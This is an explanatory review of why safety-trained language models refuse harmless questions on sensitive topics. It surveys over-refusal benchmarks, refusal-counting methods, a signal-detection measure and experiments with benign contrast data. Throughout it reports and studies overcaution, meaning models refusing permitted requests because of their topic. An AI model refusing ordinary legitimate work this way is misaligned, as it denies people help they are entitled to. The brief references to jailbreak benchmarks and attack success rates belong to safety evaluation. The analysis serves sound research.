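# Why aligned language models refuse harmless questions on sensitive topics: missing benign examples and the rival explanations

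## What topic-triggered refusal is and what each explanation predicts

Over-refusal, also called false refusal or exaggerated safety, means refusing a request that could have been answered safely and usefully. For example, a model with safety training should refuse to explain how to kill a person, but it should tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Both requests use the word "kill", and some models have refused harmless requests like the programmer's.

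The prompts that models wrongly refuse tend to mention a topic or use a word that also appears in harmful requests, such as drugs, weapons or killing. This suggests that the model has learned a topic shortcut, meaning that it refuses prompts because of their topic or wording, whatever the user intends. The pattern does not show where the shortcut came from, and the explanations differ on that point.

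### Where safety data enters training

In pretraining, the first stage of building a chat model, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. Developers don't yet teach it what to refuse, but it learns which words tend to appear together. If most texts that mention nerve agents also mention attacks, the model may connect the topic with harm before any safety training starts. One explanation is that over-refusal comes from such associations.

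Developers next use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. The safety data at this stage consists of harmful prompts with safe responses, usually refusals, and the number of these prompts is the safety volume. Most of the other data is generic benign data, meaning ordinary instructions that were not chosen to resemble the harmful prompts, with helpful answers. If every fine-tuning prompt about killing is paired with a refusal, the model could learn to refuse people who want to hurt someone, or to refuse whenever the word "kill" appears. Both rules fit the data equally well, but the second is simpler to learn. On this explanation, the model refuses harmless prompts because the data lacks benign contrasts, which are harmless prompts that share a topic or wording with harmful ones and come with helpful answers.

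In preference training, raters compare several responses to the same prompt. The classic method trains a reward model on these judgements, then uses it to score the chat model's responses during reinforcement learning. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chat model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This stage also trains safety, through comparisons in which a rater preferred the refusal. If cautious raters also preferred refusals of harmless questions about drugs, the model learned to refuse from those preferences, and no gap in the fine-tuning data is needed to explain the result. Another explanation is that too many harmful examples, or too much weight on avoiding harm, may lead the model to refuse whenever it is in doubt. The last explanation is that a small model may be unable to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, whatever data it is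 trained on.

Refusals can build up over several of these stages. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) put survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models, including checkpoints from successive training stages of the open model OLMo-3. The 32-billion-parameter version refused 9.3% of the most sensitive questions after SFT, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning. These are opinion questions, not requests for help, so the numbers do not carry over to drugs or weapons. Still, an experiment confined to SFT may miss many of the refusals in a finished model.

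### The tests

A test for over-refusal needs pseudo-harmful prompts, which are harmless but look harmful. A model's false refusal rate is the share of these prompts it refuses. This rate means little alone, because a model that answers everything scores zero. The better tests therefore also include harmful prompts and measure the share of those the model refuses, called the harmful-prompt refusal rate.

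*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings or figures of speech ("kill time"). Others name a harmless target, such as weeds, or a harmless setting, such as a video game. Others ask about definitions, historical events or the private data of fictional characters. The paper also includes 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing the safe ones, for example by changing a question about killing a Python process to one about killing a person. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, tested with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, including 24 of the 25 with harmless settings.

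Those results are now dated. The prompts are short English questions that later models handle well. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-70b, released in 2024, responds properly to nearly all 250. Failing XSTest is still clear evidence of a crude error, but a model that passes may refuse longer and less familiar prompts.

XSTest pairs prompts with similar wording, while *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs them by topic. Its data set, built mainly for research on attacks that get around safety training, contains 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on the same topics. One harmful request asks for the business model of a fake charity that enriches its owner, and its benign partner asks for a description of businesses that have misused donations in this way. A model that reacts only to single words might pass this pair, because a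 request about fraud need not contain an alarming verb, but a model that reacts to the whole topic would fail it. The paper acknowledges that some of the benign requests are borderline and that developers might disagree about whether to refuse them. With only 100 benign prompts, a few disputed cases can change the false refusal rate by several percentage points.

OR-Bench uses language models to produce a larger set of prompts than people could easily write by hand. Cui and colleagues had a model with few safety restrictions write harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrite each into five prompts that should be harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether the results were safe. This produced about 80,000 pseudo-harmful prompts, with 600 toxic ones for comparison. To test strong models, researchers mostly use a hard subset of about 1,000 safe prompts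 that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Because these prompts were chosen for having been refused, a false refusal rate of 60% on the subset does not mean that a model refuses 60% of sensitive questions in ordinary use.

A second problem with the hard subset is that some prompts labeled harmless are probably harmful, so refusing them is correct. In a worked example, Cui and colleagues assume that 10% of rewritten prompts are still harmful before the vote, and calculate that 1.8% of the prompts that pass would be harmful. They add that the real share before the vote is lower. But even half of 1.8% would be about 700 of the 80,000 prompts, and the hard subset should have a higher proportion of harmful prompts than the full set because it was selected for prompts that good models refuse.

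### Counting refusals

A model's false refusal rate depends on whether partial refusals count. Röttger and colleagues sorted every response by hand into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A typical partial refusal warns that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then lists ways to pass the time. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, for a total of nearly 60%.

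Reading responses by hand is slow, so most later work relies on one of two shortcuts. String matching looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot" at the start of a response. When Röttger and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, it gave a false refusal rate of 13.2%, while human readers had found 6.4% full and 2% partial refusals. One error was a reply about a dead hamster that began by saying sorry for the loss. For the second shortcut, they had GPT-4 classify the responses. It ranked the models in the same order as the human readers but missed most partial refusals, and it declined to classify 11 responses because they were too unsafe.

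A judge model can also err in the opposite direction, by labelling answers as refusals. Zahraei and colleagues used a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to decide whether responses to survey questions were refusals. Three people reread 500 responses that the judge had labelled refusals and, by majority vote, found a substantive answer in 136. These responses often contained a disclaimer that the model lacked the data or could not give personal opinions, followed by a numerical answer. The errors were concentrated in a few wordy models. For one of these, the Arabic model FANAR-1.9B, correcting the labels shrank the gap in refusal rate between sensitive and benign questions from 20.5 points to 1.9. Results for most of the other models hardly changed.

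This evidence doesn't justify reducing every published refusal rate by a quarter, because the judge was small and the questions asked for a number on a scale, which makes a hedged answer easy to mistake for a refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two much larger judges from different model families. They gave stable measurements of over-refusal, though they differed a good deal on which answers were unsafe. Two judges can still share a mistake. The risk of mismeasurement is greatest when an experiment changes the style of the answers along with their content. If training on benign contrasts makes a model hedge less, a judge that counts hedging as refusal will overstate the fall in refusals.

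The model itself writes a trained refusal, but many commercial services also run a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers and blocks some of them, sometimes showing an error message instead of a reply. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes automated filters of this kind on its Transparency Hub, which it uses to block help with chemical and biological weapons. A user with an innocent biology question may not be able to tell whether the model or a classifier stopped it. The difference matters for explaining over-refusal because a classifier has its own training data, so benign contrasts in the chat model's fine-tuning cannot correct it.

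### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Developers now report low refusal rates on benign requests. Anthropic reports that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, refused about one of 300 legitimate requests about elections (0.33%), and that Claude Opus 5.5, from September, refused none of the benign requests in a set about nutrition, body image and recovery from eating disorders. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported an overall refusal rate of 0.08% on benign requests, but it used different prompts, so the figures do not form a trend.

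Over-refusal is harder to avoid in cybersecurity. Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9% of a set of sensitive but permitted security requests, compared with 88.7% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. Newer models don't always over-refuse less in this area either. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that on security-related coding tasks the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more often. Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models. All of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

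Independent figures from 2026 are quite different from Anthropic's. Al Hasan and Biswas ran 21 open-weight models on OR-Bench and found false refusal rates from 0.26%, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, to 40.70%, for Airavata, an Indian model of the same size. The rate was 11.12% for Llama-3-8B and 0.80% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Much of the difference from Anthropic's figures must come from the prompts, since OR-Bench's were written to provoke refusals while the election set follows patterns of real use. Many of the audited models are also small, and several date from 2023 or 2024. But the test cannot account for the fiftyfold difference between Airavata and Qwen-2.5-7B, which are nearly equal in size and were given the same prompts.

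A model that rarely refuses can also be evasive. Anthropic separately scores how often its models dodge questions on sensitive political or social topics or answer them too cautiously. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so slightly more often than most of the company's recent models.

### Discrimination and threshold

Suppose that a change in training halves the false refusal rate. The model may have become better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones, or it may simply refuse less of everything. Discrimination is how well a model separates the two kinds of prompt, and the threshold is how readily it refuses at a given level of separation. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study perception, has a standard measure of discrimination:

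d' = z(harmful-prompt refusal rate) − z(false refusal rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is about 1.64 and z(5%) is about −1.64. One can picture the model as giving each prompt a score for apparent harm and refusing every prompt that scores above a threshold. The scores of harmful prompts form one bell curve and those of harmless prompts form another. The distance between the two peaks is d', which does not change when the threshold moves.

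A hypothetical model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones has a d' of 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5. Suppose that after retraining it refuses only 5% of the harmless prompts, but also only 80% of the harmful ones. Its d' is now 0.84 + 1.64, the same as before, so the drop in harmless refusals is therefore due only to a change in the threshold. If the model had still refused 95% of the harmful prompts, d' would have risen to about 3.3, meaning that retraining had made it better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

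Both kinds of change occur in real models. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt, full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%, and full refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 99.5% to 97.5%. This raised d' only from roughly 2.9 to 3.0, so nearly all of the improvement came from a change of threshold. By contrast, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful security requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, while helping with more of the permitted ones. If every failure to help counts as a refusal, d' doubled from about 1.6 to 3.3.

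The measure has three limitations. It assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. It is undefined when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, and unstable close to those limits. If Llama 2 had answered one more of the 200 unsafe prompts, its first figure would have been about a quarter of a point lower. The measure also depends on the pair of prompt sets used, so a d' from XSTest is not comparable with one from OR-Bench.

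The evidence is mixed on which of the two varies more across models. Cui and colleagues found that models that refused toxic prompts more often also refused safe ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.89 over 32 models, as one would expect if models differed mainly in threshold. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance. The two findings can both be true, because Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe answers, so a model that gave a harmless reply to a toxic prompt scored as safe without refusing.

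### What adding benign contrasts should change

A natural test is to hold the harmful data fixed, include benign contrasts and measure how often the model refuses harmful and harmless prompts. There are two ways to do this. Suppose the fine-tuning data has 1,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 ordinary instructions. The first design adds 1,000 contrasts, which brings the total to 12,000. The share of harmful prompts drops from 9.1% to 8.3%, and the model trains on more data. Either change might reduce refusals even if the contrasts taught the model nothing about the topic. A comparison run that adds 1,000 generic benign examples instead controls for both changes.

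In the second design, the contrasts replace 1,000 ordinary instructions, so the total number of examples and the harmful share stay the same. This avoids the dilution but removes some generic benign data, which could have its own effects. Replacing harmful prompts instead would be worse, because reducing the amount of safety data might by itself lower refusals.

Every explanation on the list is consistent with a fall in the false refusal rate, so the experiment has to measure more than that. If missing counterparts cause false refusals, contrasts should reduce them more than an equal amount of generic benign data does, and should leave the refusal of harmful prompts unchanged. If training pushed too hard toward refusal, any harmless data might reduce false refusals, and the model should also refuse fewer harmful prompts. The pretraining explanation is the hardest to separate from the missing-counterparts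 explanation. Under both, contrasts about drugs may do little for questions about weapons, since weapons would still lack counterparts. The two differ on topics for which the safety data has no prompts, where only a link from pretraining could explain refusals. The explanations are not mutually exclusive, and a real model may partly fit several rows of the table.

| Explanation | False refusal rate | Harmful-prompt refusal rate | Discrimination (d') | Finding that would favour it over the others |
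|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign counterparts are missing | Falls sharply on the topics covered | Holds | Rises | An equal amount of generic benign data does much less |
| Pretraining ties the topic to harm | Falls in part on the topics covered | Holds | Rises somewhat | The model also refuses harmless prompts on topics absent from the safety data |
| Cautious raters taught the refusals | Falls after SFT, climbs again after preference training | Holds | Rises, then slips back | Correcting the raters' comparisons works where contrasts in SFT do not last |
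| Training pushes too hard toward refusal | Falls | Falls too | Hardly moves | Generic benign data or a smaller safety volume works as well as contrasts |
| The model is too small | Small models: falls only at a cost. Large models: falls sharply | Small models: falls. Large models: holds | Small models: flat. Large models: rises | The same data separates the prompts in a larger model and not in a smaller one |

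## The case that benign counterparts are missing

### The statistical argument

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains 1,000 harmful prompts with the word "poison", all answered with refusals, and no harmless prompts with that word, such as a dog owner asking which plants could poison a pet or a crime writer checking a plot. A model could then refuse every prompt that mentions poison without making any training errors.

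During training, a loss function measures how far the model's predictions are from the responses in the data. For simplicity, we can treat each response as a choice between refusing and helping. If the model gives the correct choice a probability p, its loss on that prompt is −ln p, measured in nats. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and about 0.69 nats when p is 0.5. This simplification is fairly close to how chat models behave. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response.

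A rule based only on the topic gives every prompt about poison the same probability of refusal. The best such rule matches q, the share of those prompts that have refusals in the data, and its average loss is

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

| Benign contrasts added to 1,000 harmful prompts | Share of topic prompts with a refusal (q) | Loss per topic prompt (nats) | Total loss divided by number of contrasts |
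|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | – |
| 10 | 99% | 0.06 | 5.6 |
| 250 | 80% | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.69 | 1.4 |

A rule based on intent has zero loss in every row, so once the data contains contrasts, training favours it over the topic rule. The last column suggests that the first contrasts added have the largest effect. But a model could easily memorise ten exceptions and keep the topic rule for everything else. A dataset can also have too many contrasts. With 4,000 of them, 80% of the examples containing the word would have helpful answers, and the model might learn to help with anything about poison.

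Generic benign data does not correct a rule that refuses every prompt mentioning poison. Adding ten thousand ordinary instructions that never mention poison leaves that rule's loss at zero. Generic data does protect against shortcuts based on common phrases. If some harmful prompts begin with "Can you help me", many ordinary ones do too, and their helpful answers raise the loss of a rule that refuses the phrase.

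Missing benign examples explain how a model could learn to refuse by topic, but not why it learns that rule instead of judging intent. If every training example on a sensitive topic is harmful, topic and intent predict refusal equally well. The model may learn the topic rule first if it is simpler. The loss is then close to zero, so there is little pressure to learn anything else.

A model may also learn to refuse based on both intent and topic. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) analyses a simple linear classifier with two kinds of feature. Robust features keep their relation to the correct label everywhere, while spurious features may lose theirs outside the training data. For refusals, intent would be robust and topic spurious. In an example with one feature of each kind, both average +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless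 ones, with independent random noise of variance 1. Fitting the classifier by least squares gives each feature a weight of one third. A harmless question on a harmful topic then scores −1/3 for intent and +1/3 for topic on average, so it falls on the boundary between helping and refusing. The classifier uses both features because each is noisy, and together they predict the training labels better than either does alone. If every example gains a counterpart with the opposite intent and the same topic, the weight on topic drops to zero and the weight on intent rises to one half.

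### The precedent of toxicity classifiers

Classifiers for abusive comments had the same problem before chat models became common. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which raters had labeled as toxic or not. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

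These figures also show that a classifier can learn a word as a shortcut for toxicity even when the training data includes some harmless uses of it. About 9.6% of the comments in the held-out test set were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, then roughly 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic and a few hundred were harmless. The classifier still over-generalised, presumably because 58% is so far above the 9.6% average.

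To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 almost certainly harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, each containing an affected identity term. They wanted comments with each term to be no more likely to be toxic than comments in general. They balanced the data separately for different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. They also trained a control classifier with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles, and repeated each kind of training ten times.

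The test used template sentences, half of them toxic, with many different identity terms. For each term, Dixon and colleagues took the difference between its false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the differences. The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the targeted passages and rose to 77.7 with the random ones. With the targeted passages, the corresponding total for missed toxic comments also fell, from 36.7 to 30.7, and the classifier did about as well as before on ordinary comments. An equal amount of generic benign data did not reduce the false positive disparity, as the missing-counterparts explanation predicts. Adding targeted passages equal to less than 4% of the original data did reduce it, but by less than a third.

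Unlike this classifier, a chat model is pretrained first, but pretraining doesn't remove the problem. *SS-BERT*, a 2021 paper on toxic comments, cites an earlier finding that a classifier built on the pretrained language model BERT also gave identity terms too much weight and neglected their context. A correlation in the data can also have causes other than missing examples. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists several possible sources of the bias, including labelers' prejudice and how developers choose which comments to label.

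An imbalance can sometimes be corrected without new data. In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) weighted training examples to recover the balance that unbiased sampling would have produced, which reduced the bias without much loss of accuracy. The method needs some harmless examples to weight. The poison example has none, so the topic rule would fit the training data under any choice of weights.

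### Edited examples and their mixed record

The closest thing to a benign contrast in earlier research is counterfactually augmented data, in which people change an existing example only as much as they must to reverse its label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and the reverse. In the original reviews, "horror" appeared more often in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. The workers had no reason to change the genre, so a horror film that had a bad review now had a good one too, and the genre no longer predicted the opinion.

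After training on about 1,700 original reviews, a support vector machine, a simple classifier that weighs individual words, scored 80% on original reviews and 51% on revised ones, no better than guessing. Doubling the number of original reviews raised the score on revised reviews only to 54%, but adding the same number of revised reviews instead raised it to 87%. BERT, trained only on the original reviews, scored 82% on the revised ones. Both classifiers learned from data with the same shortcuts, but BERT relied on them much less. This is direct evidence that the data alone doesn't determine which rule a model learns. It doesn't show how strongly a modern chat model would rely on a topic shortcut.

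BERT still gained from the revised reviews. It scored 95% on that test after training on a mix of original and revised reviews, compared with 86% after training on the same number of original reviews alone. It also scored roughly four to five percentage points higher on product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.

Results for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, are less encouraging. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that edited examples helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones and sometimes made models less robust on difficult tests.

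Joshi and He's explanation is that people edit examples in only a few ways, and a model learns to rely on those. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on one type at a time. After training on edits that inserted words, it was correct on 79% of new examples of that type but only 55% of edits involving negation. When trained on the same amount of ordinary data, it was correct on 69% of the negation examples. When they included more types of edit but kept the amount of data fixed, the model did better on an unfamiliar data set.

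Edits can also introduce new shortcuts. The crowd workers often created a contradiction by adding a word such as "not", and models trained on their edits were worse at recognising when a sentence with a negation was not a contradiction. On one such test, models trained on edited data were 50% accurate, while models trained on ordinary data were 58% accurate.

Both problems could affect benign contrasts. If every harmless prompt about killing concerns a computer process, the model may learn an exception for computers and keep refusing questions about video games. If a developer makes every contrast by adding the word "legally", the model may learn to help whenever it sees that word. Allowing looser edits may fix this. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to generate counterparts with larger and more varied changes. In some settings, these were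 better than handmade minimal edits for training sentiment classifiers.

Stronger pretraining may also reduce the benefit. In another of Joshi and He's comparisons, BERT scored 60.2% on an unfamiliar inference data set after training on edited examples and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited examples and 73.8% with ordinary data. These scores measure general accuracy on new text, though. Reducing false refusals is a narrower goal, closer to that of the identity-term experiment.

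### The refusal-trigger study

The most direct test on language models comes from Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt after the harmful intent is removed. This can include the topic, harmless events and general wording such as a request for help. They argue that safety training teaches a model to associate all of this material with refusal, so it refuses harmless prompts that resemble it.

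To extract the triggers, Xue and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful prompt and write a harmless version that kept all of them, changing as little as possible. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for ways to access the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". The researchers then gave GPT-4o the new prompt and repeated the extraction if it didn't answer helpfully.

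They also had GPT-4o rewrite each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changes the wording but keeps every entity, event and action. Level 2 may drop one of these, and Level 3 may drop any number. At Level 3, the request about the filing cabinet is reduced to a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

#### Loss weights and resemblance to the training data

The training method follows Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on 256 harmful prompts paired with refusals and on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public data set. A weight α divides the loss between the two sets. At α = 1 only the harmful prompts count, and at α = 0.2 the ordinary instructions have four times the weight of the harmful prompts.

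Xue and colleagues first measured how often models refused the triggers themselves. The main model was Llama-3-Uncensored, a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that refuses very little, so most refusals after training must come from the new data.

| Test prompts | Before training | SFT, α = 1 | SFT, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Level 1 | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
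| Level 2 | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Level 3 | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The α = 1 column is little help in identifying what triggers refusals, because a model trained only on refusals refuses almost everything in the table. In the last column, refusals fall by 26 points as the prompts move away from the training data, although the first paraphrase makes almost no difference. This suggests the model responds to content more than to exact wording. The results don't separate the effect of the topic from that of the events or the phrasing, because Level 3 drops several of these at once.

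Xue and colleagues also examined hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They tested Llama 2, after training at α = 1, on general requests from a collection called Koala. The prompts the model refused had hidden states closer to those of the triggers than the prompts it answered did.

This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared states from the later layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its response. By then the state may already encode whether the model will refuse. The model refused about 95% of the triggers, so any other prompt it was about to refuse might have a similar state, whatever its topic. Comparing hidden states from the model before safety training would avoid this problem.

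#### Replacing Alpaca with matched contrasts

In their main experiment, Xue and colleagues kept the harmful data fixed and varied the benign data, using either about 22,000 examples from Alpaca or 248 benign contrasts made from the triggers and paired with helpful answers. They ran the comparison with SFT and with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic rule scores the model's responses, here by whether they are harmful.

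Refusals were counted by string matching. Any response to a harmful prompt that lacked a refusal phrase counted as a successful attack, so the attack success rate is 100% minus the refusal rate on harmful prompts. OR-Bench-Hard is the difficult subset of OR-Bench. SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI contain harmful requests. The results for Llama-3-Uncensored were as follows.

| Test | Before training | SFT with Alpaca | SFT with contrasts | RLVR with Alpaca | RLVR with contrasts |
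|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts refused** | | | | | |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% | 98.48% | 57.09% |
| JailbreakBench, benign half | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| Koala (general requests) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% | 6.67% | 4.44% |
| School maths problems | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% | 0% | 0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| **Attack success** | | | | | |
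| SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% | 8.22% | 25.33% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 5% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% | 0.30% | 9.70% |

Under SFT, the contrasts cut refusals by about 40 points on both OR-Bench-Hard and the benign half of JailbreakBench. This removed about half of the increase over the starting level that training with Alpaca had caused. The model also became somewhat less safe on all three tests of harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-Uncensored, a 7-billion-parameter model, refusals fell by a similar amount on OR-Bench-Hard, from 99.55% to 51.55%, but only from 90% to 75% on JailbreakBench.

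In their discussion of SFT, Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the level before training, but their results don't show this. On every benign test, both models refused at least as often after SFT with contrasts as before, and usually much more. Refusals fell below the starting level only in other experiments, such as the one with RLVR, where they dropped slightly on Koala.

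#### The maths problems

The Alpaca arm refused 95.75% of school maths problems under SFT. A topic shortcut doesn't explain this, because the harmful training prompts are about crimes and abuse. Xue and colleagues suggest that technical terms such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" trigger refusals in database work. That might account for some of the refused queries, but a word problem about the price of apples contains no such terms.

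If the earlier comparison also used Alpaca as its benign data, the same kind of training led the model to refuse 71% of the triggers and 96% of the maths problems. A model that refused prompts because they resembled the triggers should have refused more of the triggers than the maths problems. This model seems to have learned to refuse almost anything, as one would expect if training had pushed it too hard toward refusal. Any milder model would look good beside it, so the SFT results probably exaggerate how much the contrasts helped on sensitive topics.

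Generic benign data doesn't have to produce this result. When Qi and colleagues used Alpaca instructions paired with the original model's responses as the benign data for Llama 2, the model's win rate on a test of ordinary helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, a much smaller drop than if it had refused most ordinary requests.

The amount of benign data may explain part of the difference, because it changed along with the content. The 248 contrasts reduced over-refusal more than the 22,000 Alpaca examples did, the opposite of what we would expect if helpful answers simply diluted refusals. But the loss in Qi and colleagues' method averages over each data set, so the harmful prompts keep a fixed share of the weight however many benign examples there are. If each run passed once through its benign data, the Alpaca run took nearly 90 times as many steps and repeated the same harmful prompts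 far more often. Training on 248 random Alpaca examples for the same number of steps as the contrast run would show whether the content made the difference. Experiments with a fixed budget of examples, such as one on refusals of political questions, avoid this problem.

#### Less similar contrasts

Xue and colleagues came close to this control when they replaced their contrasts with the Level 2 and Level 3 paraphrases, which should leave the amount of benign data about the same. Llama-3-Uncensored refused 21% of the Koala requests after training on the original contrasts, 55% with Level 2 and 60% with Level 3. Attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 7.95% to 3.46% with Level 2 and 4.23% with Level 3. The Level 2 and Level 3 refusal rates are close to the 57% for Alpaca, so the content of the benign data seems to matter, not just its quantity.

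The size of the jump is puzzling, however, because a Level 2 paraphrase may drop only one detail. The one about the filing cabinet drops the word "legally" and is otherwise almost unchanged. If the model were learning that harmless people also ask about filing cabinets and offices, Level 2 should work nearly as well as the original. Perhaps contrasts have to match the harmful prompts very closely, or perhaps the model learned to treat words like "legally" as permission to help, much as Joshi and He's models learned to rely on negations. Koala requests seldom contain such words, which counts against the second explanation, but adding "legally" to harmful prompts would test it better.

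#### The reinforcement learning results

RLVR gives clearer evidence for the topic shortcut than SFT does. With Alpaca as the benign data, the model still answered every maths problem and nearly all of the database queries and Koala requests, but it refused 67% of the benign half of JailbreakBench and 98.48% of OR-Bench-Hard. The refusals are concentrated on prompts that resemble harmful ones, as we would expect from a topic shortcut but not from a general tendency to refuse.

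The contrasts reduced refusals on the benign half of JailbreakBench to 18%, only 8 points above the starting level. They did less for OR-Bench-Hard, where the model still refused 57% of prompts. Safety fell more than under SFT, with the model now failing to refuse a quarter of the SORRY-Bench prompts, up from 8%. Some of those responses may be harmless. A model that has learned to give lawful advice about filing cabinets might also answer a question about burglary with lawful advice, and string matching would count that answer as a successful attack.

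#### Did discrimination improve?

Since the contrasts lowered refusals of both harmless and harmful prompts, they might have done no more than raise the threshold for refusing. JailbreakBench is the best of these tests for checking, because its two halves cover the same topics. After SFT with Alpaca, Llama-3-Uncensored refused 96% of the benign half and all 100 harmful prompts. The measure d' is undefined at 100%, so a common correction counts half an error and uses 99.5% instead:

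- With Alpaca: d' = z(99.5%) − z(96%) = 2.58 − 1.75, or about 0.8.
- With contrasts: d' = z(97%) − z(56%) = 1.88 − 0.15, or about 1.7.

Discrimination improved, and this conclusion doesn't depend much on the correction. For the Alpaca arm to reach 1.7, the model would have to miss fewer than about one harmful prompt in 4,000. The small number of test prompts is a greater concern, because the gain of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.6. But by the same calculation, discrimination also rose from 1.3 to 1.7 for Qwen2.5-Uncensored under SFT, and from 2.1 to 2.6 for Llama-3-Uncensored under RLVR.

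OR-Bench-Hard and SORRY-Bench are larger and need no correction, although their prompts do not form pairs. Using both, d' for Llama-3-Uncensored under SFT is −0.8 with Alpaca and 1.2 with contrasts. Under RLVR, it is −0.8 with Alpaca and 0.5 with contrasts. The negative values mean the models trained with Alpaca refused a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones.

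## The case that pretraining already ties the topic to harm

In the refusal-trigger study, matched contrasts helped the models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, yet the models still refused more than half of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. One possible reason is that pretraining has already exposed the model to a great deal of text about drugs, weapons and killing before safety training begins. On this view, the base model (the model after pretraining alone) represents harmful and harmless prompts on such a topic as nearly the same, so when fine-tuning teaches it to refuse the harmful ones, it also learns to refuse the harmless ones.

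### How a refusal spreads from one prompt to another

A language model computes its answers with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. For any prompt, one can work out how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the model's score for refusing. The list of these sensitivities is the prompt's gradient. A training step that teaches the model to refuse a harmful prompt x moves each weight in proportion to the gradient of x. Other prompts pass through the same weights, so their refusal scores move too. For another prompt x′, the change is roughly

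change in refusal score for x′ ≈ η × k(x′, x) × e(x)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and e(x) is the error on x, which measures how far the model is from refusing x with certainty. The kernel k(x′, x) is the dot product of the two gradients, which is the product of the two sensitivities for each weight, summed over all weights. It is large when the same weights matter for both prompts and zero when no weight matters for both.

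Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain over-refusal with this relation. A real model chooses among many thousands of possible tokens, so their version replaces the single numbers with vectors and matrices:

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

The left side is the change in the log-probability of response y to prompt x′. G(x, y) measures the error on the training prompt, K(x′, x) contains the kernel for every pair of tokens, and A(x′) converts changes in raw token scores into changes in log-probability. Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token of the response, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

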